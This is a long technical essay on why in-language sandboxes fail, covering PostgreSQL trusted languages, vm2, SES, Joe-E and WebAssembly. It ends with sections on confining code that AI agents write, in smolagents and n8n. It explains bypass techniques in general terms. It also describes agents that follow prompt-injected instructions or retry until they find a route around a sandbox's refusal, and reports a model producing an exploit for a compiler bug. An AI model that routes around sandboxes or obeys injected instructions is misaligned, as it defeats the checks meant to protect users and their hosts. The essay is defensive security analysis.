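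Magnus Hagander would have preferred a list of what a trusted language may do, because only such a list can be complete. Greg Sabino Mullane and Lane disagreed, arguing that PostgreSQL supports several languages because each can do things the others can't, so a common list of permitted features would be of little use.

Fetter wanted tests for every rule, and new ones whenever somebody found a gap. Lane answered that tests can prove bugs are present but not that they are absent, and that this "applies in spades to security holes".

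On 30 May, a manual change posted in *Specification for Trusted PLs?* dropped the claim that a trusted language "is safe". Under the new definition, a trusted language doesn't give users access to data they would not otherwise have.

### How guests got past the whole-interpreter mask

PL/Perl's stronger design failed to stop an unprivileged user from changing the server process's environment variables, according to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2024-10979* (2024). One of these variables, `PATH`, lists the folders that the system searches for programs, so an attacker who changes it may be able to make the server start the wrong program. PostgreSQL says that such changes are often enough to run arbitrary code, even if the attacker has no account on the server's operating system. It rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

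The mask could not prevent this because Perl programs change environment variables by assigning to entries in a hash called `%ENV`, and a mask that forbade assignment to hashes would make Perl nearly useless. As with the operators that read from `ARGV`, an apparently harmless operator affected things outside the program when used on one particular variable.

PostgreSQL released the fix on 14 November 2024. Misch (2024), in *pgsql*, bases it on the principle that a trusted language must not offer any feature that changes environment variables. PL/Perl now replaces `%ENV` with a tied hash, which runs custom code whenever a program uses it. In PL/Perl, that code rejects every change and issues a warning.

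The developers also added a warning to the manual that trusted PL/Perl relies on Perl's Opcode module, which Perl's documentation describes as ineffective for this purpose. They advise administrators who can't accept that uncertainty to consider revoking ordinary users' permission to use the language. The developers still treat PL/Perl as a security boundary and issue fixes when someone bypasses it.

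Two more flaws, both in memory handling, followed in August 2026. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14670* (2026) describes a buffer overflow that occurred when a PL/Perl function returned a tied hash. The function's owner could use it to run arbitrary code under the server's operating-system account. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14677* (2026) describes a miscalculated buffer size in PL/Perl and PL/Tcl that could have the same result, but only on 32-bit builds. Neither PL/Perl's mask nor Safe Tcl's command list restricts the C code that connects these languages to the database.

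### The debate over PL/Java

PL/Java used the SecurityManager and offered finer control than the other languages. By default, its trusted and untrusted forms differed only in file access, but an administrator could define more languages with their own permissions. For example, PL/Java's documentation describes `java_tzset`, a trusted language whose functions may also change the time zone.

When OpenJDK proposed removing the SecurityManager in 2021, PL/Java's volunteer maintainer, Chapman Flack, objected on OpenJDK's security mailing list. He argued that operating-system controls were too coarse for a database process. He accepted that every trusted language in PostgreSQL might turn out to be exploitable, but argued that each was meant to supply a "layer of cheese" with small holes, alluding to the idea that several imperfect defences together can stop attacks that would get through any one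 of them.

Flack also asked OpenJDK to preserve the information in Java's `doPrivileged` calls even if it stopped enforcing permissions. Early versions of PL/Java had used a simple SecurityManager without stack inspection, and ordinary operations failed. For example, Java's library had to read random data from a system file to make an encrypted connection, and the SecurityManager blocked the read. The `doPrivileged` calls showed which file operations the library needed for itself and which came from the application. Flack argued that nobody could build a workable file check outside Java without them. He suggested replacing them with something lighter, such as an annotation.

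Ron Pressler of Oracle asked what threat PL/Java had to resist. OpenJDK's developers usually used "untrusted code" to mean code that might attack by any means, including exhausting resources. He thought a "shallow" sandbox might be enough if PL/Java only had to stop well-meant functions from causing accidents. Such a sandbox would give functions a limited set of special methods, such as methods for reading files, instead of checking every low-level operation. He considered stack inspection burdensome and "overkill" for such limited plugins.

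Flack answered that PostgreSQL's threat model lay between the two. He described a developer named Bob, whose employer has given him permission to write Java functions. Bob is probably not malicious, but his functions may receive input from a web application that anyone can use. Flack told OpenJDK that the sandbox had to protect against mistakes in Bob's code and libraries, including those an attacker could trigger with crafted input. Flack considered protection against a malicious Bob desirable, but wasn't sure that any of PostgreSQL's languages could be proven to provide it. He also pointed out that an ISO standard governs Java functions in databases, and that requiring special methods would break code that follows it.

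Flack's argument is convincing for the threat he considered essential. Someone who sends crafted input to Bob's function usually can't choose which Java methods it calls, so even a sandbox with known holes may keep a mistake in a file name from exposing the server's files. But PostgreSQL promises more. Its 2024 advisory treats the author of a PL/Perl function as the attacker, so a sandbox that a skilled author can escape is not enough. Flack acknowledged that PostgreSQL's core developers might disagree with him. Pressler objected mainly that the sandbox burdened Java's maintainers while benefiting only a few projects, such as PL/Java.

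### PL/Java on Java 24

OpenJDK went ahead and disabled the SecurityManager in Java 24, so PL/Java can no longer enforce a policy on that version or later. Administrators can keep the old protections by staying on Java 23 or earlier. On newer versions, only superusers can create Java functions, even in a language that PostgreSQL lists as trusted. The untrusted form of PL/Java has also lost its limits.

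Functions that ordinary users wrote under the old policy may still be in the database and would now run without that policy's restrictions. PL/Java therefore runs a function only if an administrator has added its language to a list of those allowed to run unprotected. The documentation advises administrators to audit the existing functions first.

It also recommends the protections that Java still has. Administrators can block native code and low-level memory access, and can load fewer of Java's modules so that functions cannot use the rest. In early 2025, one setting reduced the number of loaded modules from 48 to nine, and all of PL/Java's example functions still ran. Administrators can make exceptions for particular modules, such as letting one call native code, but standard Java no longer offers finer control.

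## Why the same failure kept recurring, and whether it had to

PostgreSQL lost or replaced the sandboxes behind three of its four languages. The three worked in different ways, but each depended on an assumption about what guest code could do, and people found ways to violate that assumption. The two JavaScript designs failed in the same way.

| Mechanism | What it assumed | Main route around it | What ended or limited its use |
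|---|---|---|---|
| Python's rexec | Guest code cannot use a function it cannot name | Introspection, and deleting the guest's own table of built-ins | Van Rossum disabled it as unsafe |
| Perl's Safe | Code compiled without forbidden operators stays harmless | Guest code that runs after the compartment has closed | Perl's documentation warns against using it on untrusted code |
| Java's SecurityManager | Sensitive methods check their callers, and the stack shows who is responsible | Trusted classes that act for the guest | OpenJDK disabled it, mainly for disuse and maintenance cost |
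| Node's vm, with vm2 | vm promises no security; vm2 assumes that every host object reaches the guest through a proxy | Errors and promises that the engine hands over directly | The maintainers of both advise against using them for code from strangers |
| Deno's flags | Every request passes a check that reads it as the operating system will | Other spellings, links and unchecked functions | Deno recommends further layers for untrusted code |

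### Kinds of bypass

The bypasses fall into seven kinds, and most kinds turned up in more than one language.

| What the attacker did | Examples |
|---|---|
| Followed references from a permitted object to a forbidden one | Python's classes and frames; the `constructor` property in Node |
| Changed something the check relied on | Rexec's table of built-ins; Safe's mask; vm2's internal arrays |
| Made the check and the operation read one request differently | Safelite's file mode; Deno's paths and prompts |
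| Got trusted code to do the work | Java's confused deputies; error messages from Python's `compile` |
| Had code run where the restrictions did not apply | Perl's `DESTROY` methods; programs started from Deno |
| Used a function that had no check | Environment variables in HotJava; Deno's copies of Node functions |
| Exploited a memory error in the runtime | The first Java releases; PL/Perl in 2026 |

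Some sandbox flaws are much easier to fix than others. A developer can often add a missing check in a line or two. But removing the references between objects that let code escape would mean changing how objects work in the language, so the developers of Python's restricted mode and vm2 blocked those references one at a time.

Moving the checks changes which kinds of bypass occur. Deno puts its checks outside JavaScript, so it avoids the problem of code following object references to reach something forbidden, but it has to deal with paths and addresses that can have more than one meaning.

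Developers of new sandboxes have also repeated old mistakes. OSV's *CVE-2026-25533* (2026) describes an escape that used endless recursion and error objects to get out of Enclave, a JavaScript sandbox for code written by AI agents. vm2 had fixed a similar flaw in version 3.6.11. OSV's *GHSA-58jh-xv4v-pcx4* (2026) reports that another library, sandboxjs, did not wrap functions' return values, so a guest could obtain an array containing the host's `Function`.

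### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on an in-language sandbox has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The guest shares objects, or at least a runtime, with a host that has authority.
2. The sandbox must check every route from what they share to that authority.
3. New features of the language add routes.
4. One missed route is enough for an attacker.
5. Therefore the sandbox cannot be the only barrier against hostile code.

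A sandbox's developers have to avoid leaving a hole anywhere, and keep doing so as the language changes, so nobody has good grounds for relying on the sandbox alone. This doesn't prove that any particular sandbox has a hole.

A simple calculation shows how quickly small risks add up. Suppose a runtime has 1,000 checks, each of which is right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent of each other. The chance of at least one hole is

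1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 percent. With only ten checks of the same quality, it would be about 1 percent. To get 1,000 checks down to 1 percent, the developers would have to make each one right with probability 0.99999. With 2,200 checks, about the number of methods in which Java had to check permissions or raise privileges, the figure rises to 89 percent.

Real errors tend to cluster because developers repeat a misunderstanding wherever it applies. Python's new-style classes, for example, lacked nearly all the checks that classic classes had. In the extreme case, all 1,000 checks depend on one assumption that has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of a hole is then also 0.1 percent, but if the assumption is wrong, every check fails. Clustering lowers the chance of a hole below the 63 percent expected from independent errors, but makes a hole more damaging when it occurs.

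The calculation also treats all checks as equally likely to be right. If 990 of them are certain to be right and the other ten are right with probability 0.9, the average is still 0.999, but the chance of a hole is 65 percent. Some holes also come from the way two pieces of code interact rather than from any single check, and a thousand checks make 499,500 pairs. The 63 percent figure therefore illustrates scale and is not an estimate for any real runtime.

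### Four more withdrawals

Four other projects have withdrawn in-language restrictions of their own, though not all because of bypasses.

The Ruby language could mark data from outside the program as tainted and, depending on a "safe level" stored in the variable `$SAFE`, refuse to use it in dangerous operations. On Ruby's issue tracker, the developer Charles Nutter objected that safe levels required checks in nearly every piece of C code attached to Ruby, including extensions. This made extension developers responsible for complete mediation. A participant in the Ruby discussion *$SAFE should be removed* wanted users to know that the feature did not give the guarantees they thought it did.

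Ruby 2.3 dropped the `$SAFE` levels above 1. Sasada's *Make `$SAFE` process global state and allow to set 0 again* reports that Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, considered level 1 similar to a warning and not a security feature, and that the other levels were removed mainly because nobody used `$SAFE` correctly. Naruse's *Remove $SAFE, taint and trust* says that nobody used it any more. Rack, a library through which Ruby web applications receive their input, did not even mark that input as tainted. Saeloun's *Ruby 2.7 removes taint checking mechanism* (2020) mentions several vulnerabilities as another reason. Ruby 2.7 kept the marking functions but made them do nothing.

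PHP's safe mode was meant for web servers shared by several customers. In a reply to a bug report by wez (2001), another PHP developer called it an unsupported feature that "gives a false sense of security", but it remained until version 5.4. The manual page for PHP's *Safe Mode* described it as "architecturally incorrect" to solve the problem of securing shared servers inside PHP, but explained that many hosting companies used safe mode because the alternatives in the web server and operating system weren't very realistic. PHP's developers knew that the check was in the wrong place, but kept it until users had an alternative, or at least until they could tell users to find one.

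Microsoft's .NET Framework had Code Access Security, which examined the call stack much as Java's SecurityManager did. In version 4, Microsoft moved away from the policy that assigned permissions to code but kept investing in sandboxes for partially trusted programs, which it later abandoned too. Its *How to* page on such sandboxes now says that Code Access Security is not supported as a security boundary, especially for code of unknown origin, and that .NET Core and .NET 5 onwards do not include it. *SYSLIB0003* adds that what remains in .NET Framework no longer gets security fixes.

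AngularJS, a framework for building web pages, let developers put expressions in page templates and ran them in a sandbox. The AngularJS team added the sandbox to discourage developers from putting too much program logic in templates, according to a team post reprinted by tutorialcoders (2016). Attackers who could insert an expression into a template found ways to escape the sandbox and run arbitrary JavaScript. Google's *AngularJS expression sandbox bypass* says that Google did not count these escapes as vulnerabilities, although the framework's developers patched all the known ones. The security company PortSwigger names five researchers who broke one strengthened version of the sandbox.

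The developers removed the sandbox in version 1.6 because people kept relying on it for security. W3Cschool's *Guide*, a copy of the framework's security documentation, points out that an attacker who controls a template can do harm even if the sandbox is perfect. Here the sandbox was itself a risk because it encouraged developers to accept templates from strangers.

### Removing routes instead of checking them

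Object-capability languages remove most of the routes to authority that a sandbox would otherwise have to check. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that is itself the permission to use the object it points to. Code without a reference to a log cannot reach the log through a file name or global function, so the sandbox needs no check to stop that code from writing to it.

E, an early language of this kind, relied largely on checks at run time. *Joe-E*, by Mettler, Wagner and Close, describes another such language, a subset of Java. A verifier checks each source file and rejects code that breaks the subset's rules, and the ordinary Java compiler then compiles whatever passes.

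The first example in the Joe-E paper is a log that other code may add to but not alter. The class keeps its text in a private field and offers one method, which appends. In ordinary Java, a reviewer would have to read the whole application to confirm that the log is safe, because code anywhere in it might use reflection to open the private field. Joe-E blocks that use of reflection and forbids programs to define methods in native code, so the reviewer only has to read the one class. For this property, the code that someone must trust is now small enough that Anderson would have accepted it, provided the underlying language's guarantees hold.

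Several of Joe-E's rules close routes that attackers used elsewhere. It bans custom finalizers, which Java calls when it discards an object, as Perl calls `DESTROY`. It requires exceptions to be immutable, because an exception could otherwise carry a capability to code that catches it but was not supposed to have that capability. Host errors reached vm2's guests this way. Joe-E also stops code from catching serious errors such as a stack overflow, because a malicious caller could trigger one partway through a trusted method, catch it, and exploit the object that the method left half-changed.

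A host can still run guest code in the same process and share data with it with little overhead. Mettler and colleagues describe an image viewer that accepts plugins for new file formats. The plugin's only method takes the bytes of an image and returns the pixels. The verifier confirms that the plugin is immutable, so it can't keep data from one image and leak it into the next. The plugin also never receives a reference to a file or a network connection, so at worst it can decode an image incorrectly.

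The difficulty returns with Java's standard library, whose designers assumed that any code could open any file. Joe-E's developers had to go through the library and approve only the methods that respect the rules, a process they call taming. Java's `File` class shows what this involves:

- One constructor takes a path as text and gives access to that file, so Joe-E excludes it.
- `getParentFile` returns the folder that contains a file. A guest with one file could call it repeatedly until it reached the top of the disk, so Joe-E excludes this too.
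- Another constructor takes a folder and a name and returns the file inside that folder, which is safe. But if the folder is missing, Java treats the name as a path from the top of the disk. Joe-E offers a wrapper that refuses a missing folder.

An auditor could easily overlook that last case. A security review of E's equivalent list found a number of methods that broke the rules and had been allowed by mistake. Mettler and colleagues thought they might have made similar mistakes and called taming "a substantial weakness in our approach".

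Somebody still has to judge every method, but forgetting one is safer in Joe-E. A method that nobody has considered is unavailable, including any that a later Java release adds, whereas a method that Java's maintainers forgot stayed open.

Joe-E's restrictions rule out most existing Java code, and any ordinary Java in the same application must be fully trusted. The language also doesn't limit processor time or memory. Guest code still shares the Java runtime, so a type confusion flaw there would let it forge the references on which Joe-E's security depends.

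### Routes that lead nowhere

JavaScript seems well suited to the same approach, because the language leaves input and output to the browser or runtime. *Google Caja* describes Caja as a Google project to build an object-capability sandbox inside the JavaScript virtual machine. Caja rewrote third-party code so that a web page could include it safely.

One attack on Caja depended on a change in JavaScript. According to the security company Securitum, a researcher had first disguised the name `window`, the browser's global object, by writing a letter as a numeric code. The 2015 edition of JavaScript then added a new notation for such codes, which Caja's developers had not considered. Caja's parser followed the older standard and rejected the new notation, so the researcher also needed a fault in how the parser handled comments to get it through. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Vulnerabilities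 in Caja Tool* reports holes in Caja that could have let attackers run scripts on the Google Docs domain. Google archived the project in January 2021, and its notice says that nobody had actively maintained Caja to keep up with web security research, which had led to several vulnerability reports.

Agoric, a company that develops a smart contract platform, took a different approach with two JavaScript libraries, described in *Realms-shim Security Updates* (Warner, 2019). The realms-shim created a new realm, which is a complete set of built-in objects, for guest code. SES (Secure ECMAScript) froze that realm's built-ins so that one guest could not alter an object that another relied on.

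The realms-shim had to run guest code through JavaScript's own `eval`, which in its direct form gives the code access to variables in the surrounding scope. The library therefore looked up each global name in the guest's code through a proxy. The proxy returned the real `eval` once, for the library's own use, and then a safe replacement.

On 14 September 2019, a programmer known as XmiliaH, who later maintained vm2, reported a way to interrupt the switch. The guest code called itself repeatedly so that the stack overflowed after the library had enabled the real `eval` but before the proxy had disabled it. The next time the guest code looked up `eval`, it got the real one.

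People reported three more full escapes over the next eight days. In one, the library rejected text that looked like an HTML comment by throwing an error object from the host's realm, and the guest could follow that object's references to the host. Another exploited the function that was supposed to clean such errors. The function used JavaScript syntax that implicitly looks up an array's iterator method, which a guest could replace with its own.

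More holes followed in October. Warner (2019), in *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security*, traces one of them to a pair of changes that were each safe alone. Agoric's developers had turned a mandatory check of the guest's source into one entry in a list of transformations. Later, to guard against tampering, they joined the parts of that list with a function whose first argument determines what kind of list it returns. The guest supplied that argument, so it could make the function return a list without the check.

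Warner then asked which of eleven recent holes would have mattered in a simpler design, where host and guest share one set of frozen built-ins and the `Function` constructor no longer leads to the host's global object. Eight would have been harmless, because although the guest would still have obtained an object it was not supposed to have, it could not have changed that object or used it to reach anything else.

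This is the best evidence against the premise that one missed route is enough for an escape. In vm2, nearly any host object gives a guest the host's full authority, because the host's built-ins are so powerful. Removing that power would prevent many leaks from becoming escapes, but the other three holes would have remained dangerous, including the interrupted switch and the list without its check.

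Agoric stopped fixing the realms-shim that October, leaving some reported holes open, and moved SES to the simpler design. SES now implements what its developers call Hardened JavaScript. Each guest has a compartment with its own global object, and all compartments share the frozen built-ins. SES gets about 278,000 downloads a week, according to Socket's *SES*.

It has had serious flaws since. *Disclosure of Hardened JavaScript shim (ses) vulnerability CVE-2023-39532* (Kowal, 2023) describes how guest code could use the host's dynamic import, an expression that loads a module while a program runs. On Node.js, this let guest code run with all the user's authority. OSV's *CVE-2023-39532* (2023) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. Dynamic import is part of JavaScript's syntax rather than an object, so freezing objects does not block it. Agoric's earlier library had searched the source text for it,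 and the attack evidently evaded a similar search by placing another operator in front of it.

OSV's *CVE-2025-32792* (2025) describes how guest code in an SES compartment could see variables that a web page declared at the top level of a script with `let`, `const` or `class`. SES replaces the global object, but JavaScript keeps these variables outside it. In both cases, the language had two ways to do something, and the sandbox covered only one.

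GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Ses package* lists these two flaws, while GitLab has 45 entries for vm2 in 2026 alone. Part of the gap may be because vm2 gets more attention, since it has several times as many downloads. But the kinds of flaw differ too, and the SES list has nothing like vm2's long series of leaked host objects.

### Languages that leave features out

If new features add escape routes, a designer can choose a language with few features and avoid adding more. Starlark, which Google developed for configuring its build tool Bazel, looks like Python but has no classes, and its programs cannot catch exceptions or examine call frames. They also cannot get from a string to its class, which was the first step on the path that defeated rexec and led to the type of open files. A Starlark program has no functions for files or the network unless the host adds them, and by default the language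 forbids recursion and unbounded loops, which makes it harder for a program to run forever.

Roblox, an online games platform, runs its users' scripts in Luau, a version of Lua. Luau's developers removed Lua's file functions and made the standard libraries read-only. They also stopped scripts from loading compiled bytecode, because the interpreter trusts bytecode and a forged version can corrupt its memory. Python had trusted Rigo's forged file in a similar way.

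Angelico had warned that building a language from nothing would be a gigantic job, and both of these languages had a large company to pay for it. Their users also give up most existing libraries. Some risk remains in the functions the host offers to scripts, since each one is a possible new route out of the sandbox and somebody must review it. The interpreter itself is also a risk. Luau's is written in C++, so a memory error in it could let a script bypass every rule of the language.

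### Separate memory inside one process

WebAssembly removes the shared objects. A WebAssembly program, or module, has its own block of memory, and the runtime prevents it from accessing memory outside that block. The module can call its own functions and those the host has given it, but it has no instruction for opening a file or making a system call. In this basic form, only numbers cross the boundary, so the module has no `constructor` property to follow.

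Figma, whose browser-based design software runs plugins from outside developers, switched to WebAssembly because of the realms-shim holes. Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) says the company had picked the realms-shim because plugins ran as fast as ordinary JavaScript and developers could use the browser's debugger. Its *How to build a plugin system on the web* had considered WebAssembly from the start. When XmiliaH published the first hole, Figma stopped approving new plugins the same day, and a few days later it blocked updates to existing ones. It shipped the replacement on 25 September, eleven days after the first report. An audit of published plugins found no sign that anyone had exploited the holes.

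Figma replaced the realms-shim with QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine written in C, which it compiled to WebAssembly. A plugin's JavaScript objects are now stored as bytes inside the WebAssembly module's memory, so the browser's engine cannot treat them as its own objects. Figma considers the realms-shim's whole class of flaws impossible in this design, and accepted that some plugins would run somewhat slower.

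The arrangement also removes most of the guest's language from the reference monitor. If an attacker finds a memory error in QuickJS, or a new JavaScript feature opens a route through its built-ins, the attacker gains control of QuickJS. But QuickJS can reach only the module's memory and the functions that Figma provides, so the attacker gains no authority that the plugin didn't already have.

The functions the host provides still need careful review. One that opens whatever path the guest names would be a confused deputy, just as it would in Java. WebAssembly has also gained features that bring objects back across the boundary. One lets a module catch JavaScript exceptions, and vm2 had to remove that feature.

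The runtime remains shared as well, and it must translate the guest's instructions correctly. In CVE-2026-2796, according to Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, the compiler in a JavaScript engine's WebAssembly component produced wrong machine code. Anthropic gave Claude a virtual machine, a program that could tell whether an attack had worked, and about 350 attempts, and Claude produced an exploit for the bug. WebAssembly leaves far fewer places where a mistake matters, but a mistake in one of them can still expose the whole process. If models can turn such mistakes into exploits without much human effort, defenders can rely less on exploits being hard to write.

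### Kernels and hypervisors have holes too

A defender of in-language sandboxes might object that operating systems have the same problems. Kernels and hypervisors share a machine with their guests, gain new features and have been escaped too. If one missed route is enough to rule out rexec, it should also rule out the out-of-process isolation that critics recommend instead.

The premises hold for kernels too, but the interface between guest and monitor is much narrower. Linux offers programs a few hundred system calls. A process can permanently give up most of them before it runs guest code, and the strictest standard setting leaves just four: reading and writing files that are already open, exiting, and returning from a signal. Under that setting, system calls added in later versions of Linux give the guest no new escape routes. In the Python of rexec's day, each attribute of each object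 was a possible escape route, and a new release could add hundreds without anyone intending to change the sandbox.

The kind of data that crosses the interface matters as much as the interface's size. A program passes numbers and blocks of bytes to the kernel. These have no references that lead back to the kernel's objects and no methods that the kernel might call by mistake, as Safelite did when it called the guest's equality method. A similar problem remains, because a program can change a block of bytes after the kernel has checked it, but kernel developers can avoid this by having the kernel copy the block first and check the copy.

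A virtual machine's guest has yet another interface, made up of a simulated processor, memory and some devices. Device designs change more slowly than programming languages, and a hypervisor can leave out devices that the guest doesn't need.

Kernels are still large. Linux has millions of lines of code, far more than the system Anderson judged too large to verify. Counting its system calls also understates how much of the kernel a guest can reach, because a single call can pass commands to any of thousands of device drivers. Microsoft's refusal to treat shared-kernel containers as a boundary between hostile tenants is consistent with this. The difference between a language runtime and a kernel is one of degree, and a carelessly configured container might give its guest more ways to escape than a well-designed WebAssembly host.

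The conclusion holds for the five mechanisms in the opening table and for any design that leaves a large, changing language between hostile code and the host's authority. It is weaker for WebAssembly with a handful of host functions, where the main objection is that the code shares a process with the host. Even there, a second barrier is worth having, because an interpreter and a kernel come from different developers and fail for different reasons. It is more reasonable to assume that these two fail independently than to assume the same of 1,000 checks in one runtime. If the sandbox has a 63 percent chance of a usable hole and the kernel's restrictions have a 5 percent chance, an attacker has about a 3 percent chance of finding holes in both. That calculation does not apply when the host process already holds what the attacker wants, as PostgreSQL's server does.

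## Confining code and commands written by AI agents

In an AI agent, a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until it marks the task as finished. Many agents act by writing code, which the host runs immediately, usually before anyone has read it. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial for the agent framework smolagents, argues that code suits agents better than the usual format, a list of tool names and arguments, because code lets a model nest actions and keep results in variables for later.

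### Code that is neither trusted nor hostile

A sandbox that can be bypassed is suitable for code that is merely faulty, but not for code whose author is looking for gaps in it. An AI agent can write either kind, and may switch from one to the other in the middle of a task.

Much of the danger comes from ordinary mistakes by the model. Hugging Face considers this risk low but reports cases in which a model attempted to run potentially dangerous code while trying to help. A guard rail handles such mistakes about as well as those of a human programmer.

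An agent that browses the web is exposed to prompt injection. It may open a page containing harmful instructions, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Whoever wrote the page then decides what the code does, so the user's trust in the model, even if well founded, is little reason to trust the code. If the agent is open to the public, a stranger can also just ask it for harmful code.

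An agent may also go beyond what its user permitted while working on its task, even without a hostile aim. An ordinary program usually stops when a sandbox refuses a request, but an agent reads the error message and writes new code. The smolagents interpreter responds to a forbidden import by listing the permitted ones, which helps the model correct a mistake. If none of those modules will do the job, the model may look for another way to get the same result.

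Retrying weakens the case for guard rails even if the agent chooses blindly. Suppose one in every hundred routes to a resource has no check, and the agent picks routes at random. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.01. After 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

or about 39 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model often repeats itself, and many agents would give up long before the fiftieth. On the other hand, a model may know published escapes from its training data and so choose better than at random.

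Through prompt injection, planted instructions can lead an untampered model to write targeted malicious code. Hugging Face's tutorial for version 1.13 of smolagents listed prompt injection as a danger. That is hard to reconcile with its more reassuring claim that such code would require a supply chain attack, in which somebody has tampered with the model itself.

A guard rail may therefore be enough for an agent that reads only trusted material and could do little damage. Once the agent reads web pages, emails or other people's documents, the host has to plan for hostile code, regardless of who made the model.

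### The interpreter inside smolagents

By default, smolagents runs the agent's Python on the user's machine. It uses an interpreter written by Hugging Face, `LocalPythonExecutor`, instead of the standard one. `LocalPythonExecutor` turns the code into a syntax tree (a structured representation of the program) and carries out its operations one by one.

The interpreter rejects any operation that its developers have not defined. Angelico described this approach, starting from nothing and adding features, after his own sandbox failed. The interpreter also allows only listed imports, with eleven fairly harmless modules on the default list, and stops a loop after a million iterations.

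But the interpreter runs inside ordinary Python, and the agent's code handles ordinary Python objects. The permitted module `random`, for example, holds a reference to `os`, which can start other programs. The interpreter has to block that route, as restricted mode had to block the routes from a string to the file type.

The interpreter also can't control what a library does once the agent's code has called it. In Hugging Face's example, a user authorises Pillow, an image-processing library, and the agent can then fill the disk with thousands of images without breaking any of the interpreter's rules. *Autonomous AI Agents*, by the security company NCC Group, advises against authorising any extra imports. It recommends that developers write a specific tool, with its own limits, for each service or database the agent needs, and leave the generated code to do logic, arithmetic and text handling.

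Hugging Face changed its description of the interpreter several times. An early edition of *Secure code execution* called it "designed for security" but not watertight. The 1.13 tutorial stated that no local Python sandbox could be watertight, and that only isolating generated code from the user's own environment would make it secure.

NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes one of the escapes that followed. In smolagents 1.14.0, code could use permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code, although the interpreter checked it both before and during execution. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-5120*, version 1.17.0 fixed the flaw. Version 1.21.0 blocked calls to "dunder" methods, whose names begin and end with two underscores, including `__subclasses__`, which had let guest code search for the file type in Python 2. The announcement, *smolagents v1.21.0 is here!*, still told users to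 run untrusted code elsewhere.

That repair also seems to have been incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) describes a further flaw in how the interpreter handles function calls, `with` statements and assignments such as `+=`, and attributes it to an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw. One of the last two holes in pysandbox came from context managers, which `with` statements use.

NVD calls the interpreter a "core security boundary". The tutorials had never described it that way, though the reference manual had come closer. In the edition for version 1.25.0, released in May 2026 after all these escapes, Hugging Face's *Python code executors* described the restrictions as "making it suitable for running untrusted code". Hugging Face changed the sentence for the next version, 1.26.0, and the page now reads "It is not a security sandbox".

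### Moving the agent's code elsewhere

The manual directs users to remote executors, which send the generated code to another environment and return the result. Hugging Face's *smolagents* lists Docker containers and the cloud services Modal, Blaxel and E2B. According to Hugging Face, Blaxel's virtual machines resume from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds, so starting a separate machine need not delay an agent much. In AG2, another agent framework, developers can use the model provider's sandbox, which needs no setup but accepts no custom packages, or supply an environment such as Docker or E2B, according to AG2's *Code execution*.

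For a time, smolagents also had an executor that ran Pyodide, a version of the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, inside a Deno process. The announcement, *New in smolagents v1.20.0*, said that isolated code would have no access to the host, but called the feature an initial implementation with known limitations. Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, still listed the executor in May, but the manual for 1.26.0 does not list it.

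The results that a remote executor sends back can themselves be dangerous. Python can save objects in the pickle format, and loading a pickled object can run code chosen by whoever made it. If the host loads pickled results from a sandbox, the guest's code can run on the host, however strong the sandbox is. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) describes an unsafe use of pickle in smolagents' remote executor that let attackers run arbitrary code. By default, smolagents now exchanges only JSON, a data format that can't make the host run code when it is loaded. Perl's Safe had a similar problem with objects returned by a compartment.

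In the simplest setup, smolagents calls the language model from the user's machine and sends only the generated code to the sandbox, so the sandbox never receives the model's API key. But when an agent manages other agents, its code has to call the model from inside the sandbox, which fails without the key. Hugging Face's 2025 tutorial solved this by moving the whole agent into the sandbox and passing in an access token as an environment variable.

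The tutorial's Docker example limits memory to 512 megabytes and processes to 100, and runs the code as an unprivileged user. These measures don't protect the token, which is now inside the container with the generated code. The example's agents use the default local interpreter, which is again the only barrier between the code and the token. The example doesn't restrict network access, so code that escaped the interpreter could send the token to an outside server.

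### n8n's JavaScript and Python runners

n8n is an automation product in which users connect steps, called nodes, into a workflow that might read an email, look up a customer and send a reply. The Code node runs JavaScript or Python that the user supplies. Some of this code comes from language models, since n8n had features that generated it. According to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*, version 3.0 removes two of these features but keeps the JavaScript they produced.

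The product is an attractive target because it stores credentials for the services it connects. The attacks in its advisories generally require an account with permission to edit workflows. But if an agent writes a workflow's code, someone who can influence the agent's input may not need such an account.

n8n has used sandboxes in several places, and researchers have escaped from most of them. Users can write short expressions in many of a node's fields. OSV's *CVE-2025-68613* describes a flaw in which n8n evaluated these in a context that it had not isolated sufficiently, so an expression could run code with all of n8n's privileges. n8n also parsed expressions and rejected dangerous constructs before running them. According to SecurityWeek's *N8n Vulnerabilities Could Lead to Remote Code Execution*, the security company JFrog got past this check with a deprecated JavaScript statement that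 the parser still accepted. RestrictedPython and Caja had also had trouble with constructs that their checkers accepted or misread.

Python code in n8n originally ran in Pyodide. Trovato (2026), in *Technical Advisory*, reports that code could escape Pyodide and run system commands on the host. WebAssembly gives Pyodide its own memory, but Pyodide lets Python code use JavaScript objects, so the protection depends on what those objects can reach.

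n8n released version 2.0 on 8 December 2025 (*2.0.0*, 2025). According to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*, this version removed Pyodide, blocked the Code node's access to environment variables and turned off the node that runs shell commands. It also made task runners the default. A task runner is a separate process that executes the user's code and sends back the result.

n8n announced that all code would now run "in isolated environments with limited access". How isolated depends on a setting.

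| Setting | Where the code runs | What it can reach after an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Runners off (possible in version 1) | n8n's main process | Everything n8n can reach |
| Internal mode | A child process under n8n's own user account | The same files and credentials as n8n |
| External mode | A separate container | That container, including other tasks running there |

A second process adds little protection if it runs under the same user account as the first, as it does in n8n's internal mode. n8n's *Set up task runners* now calls this mode "insecure by design", although it was the default. But *Harden task runners* still starts by assuming that Code node executions are secure.

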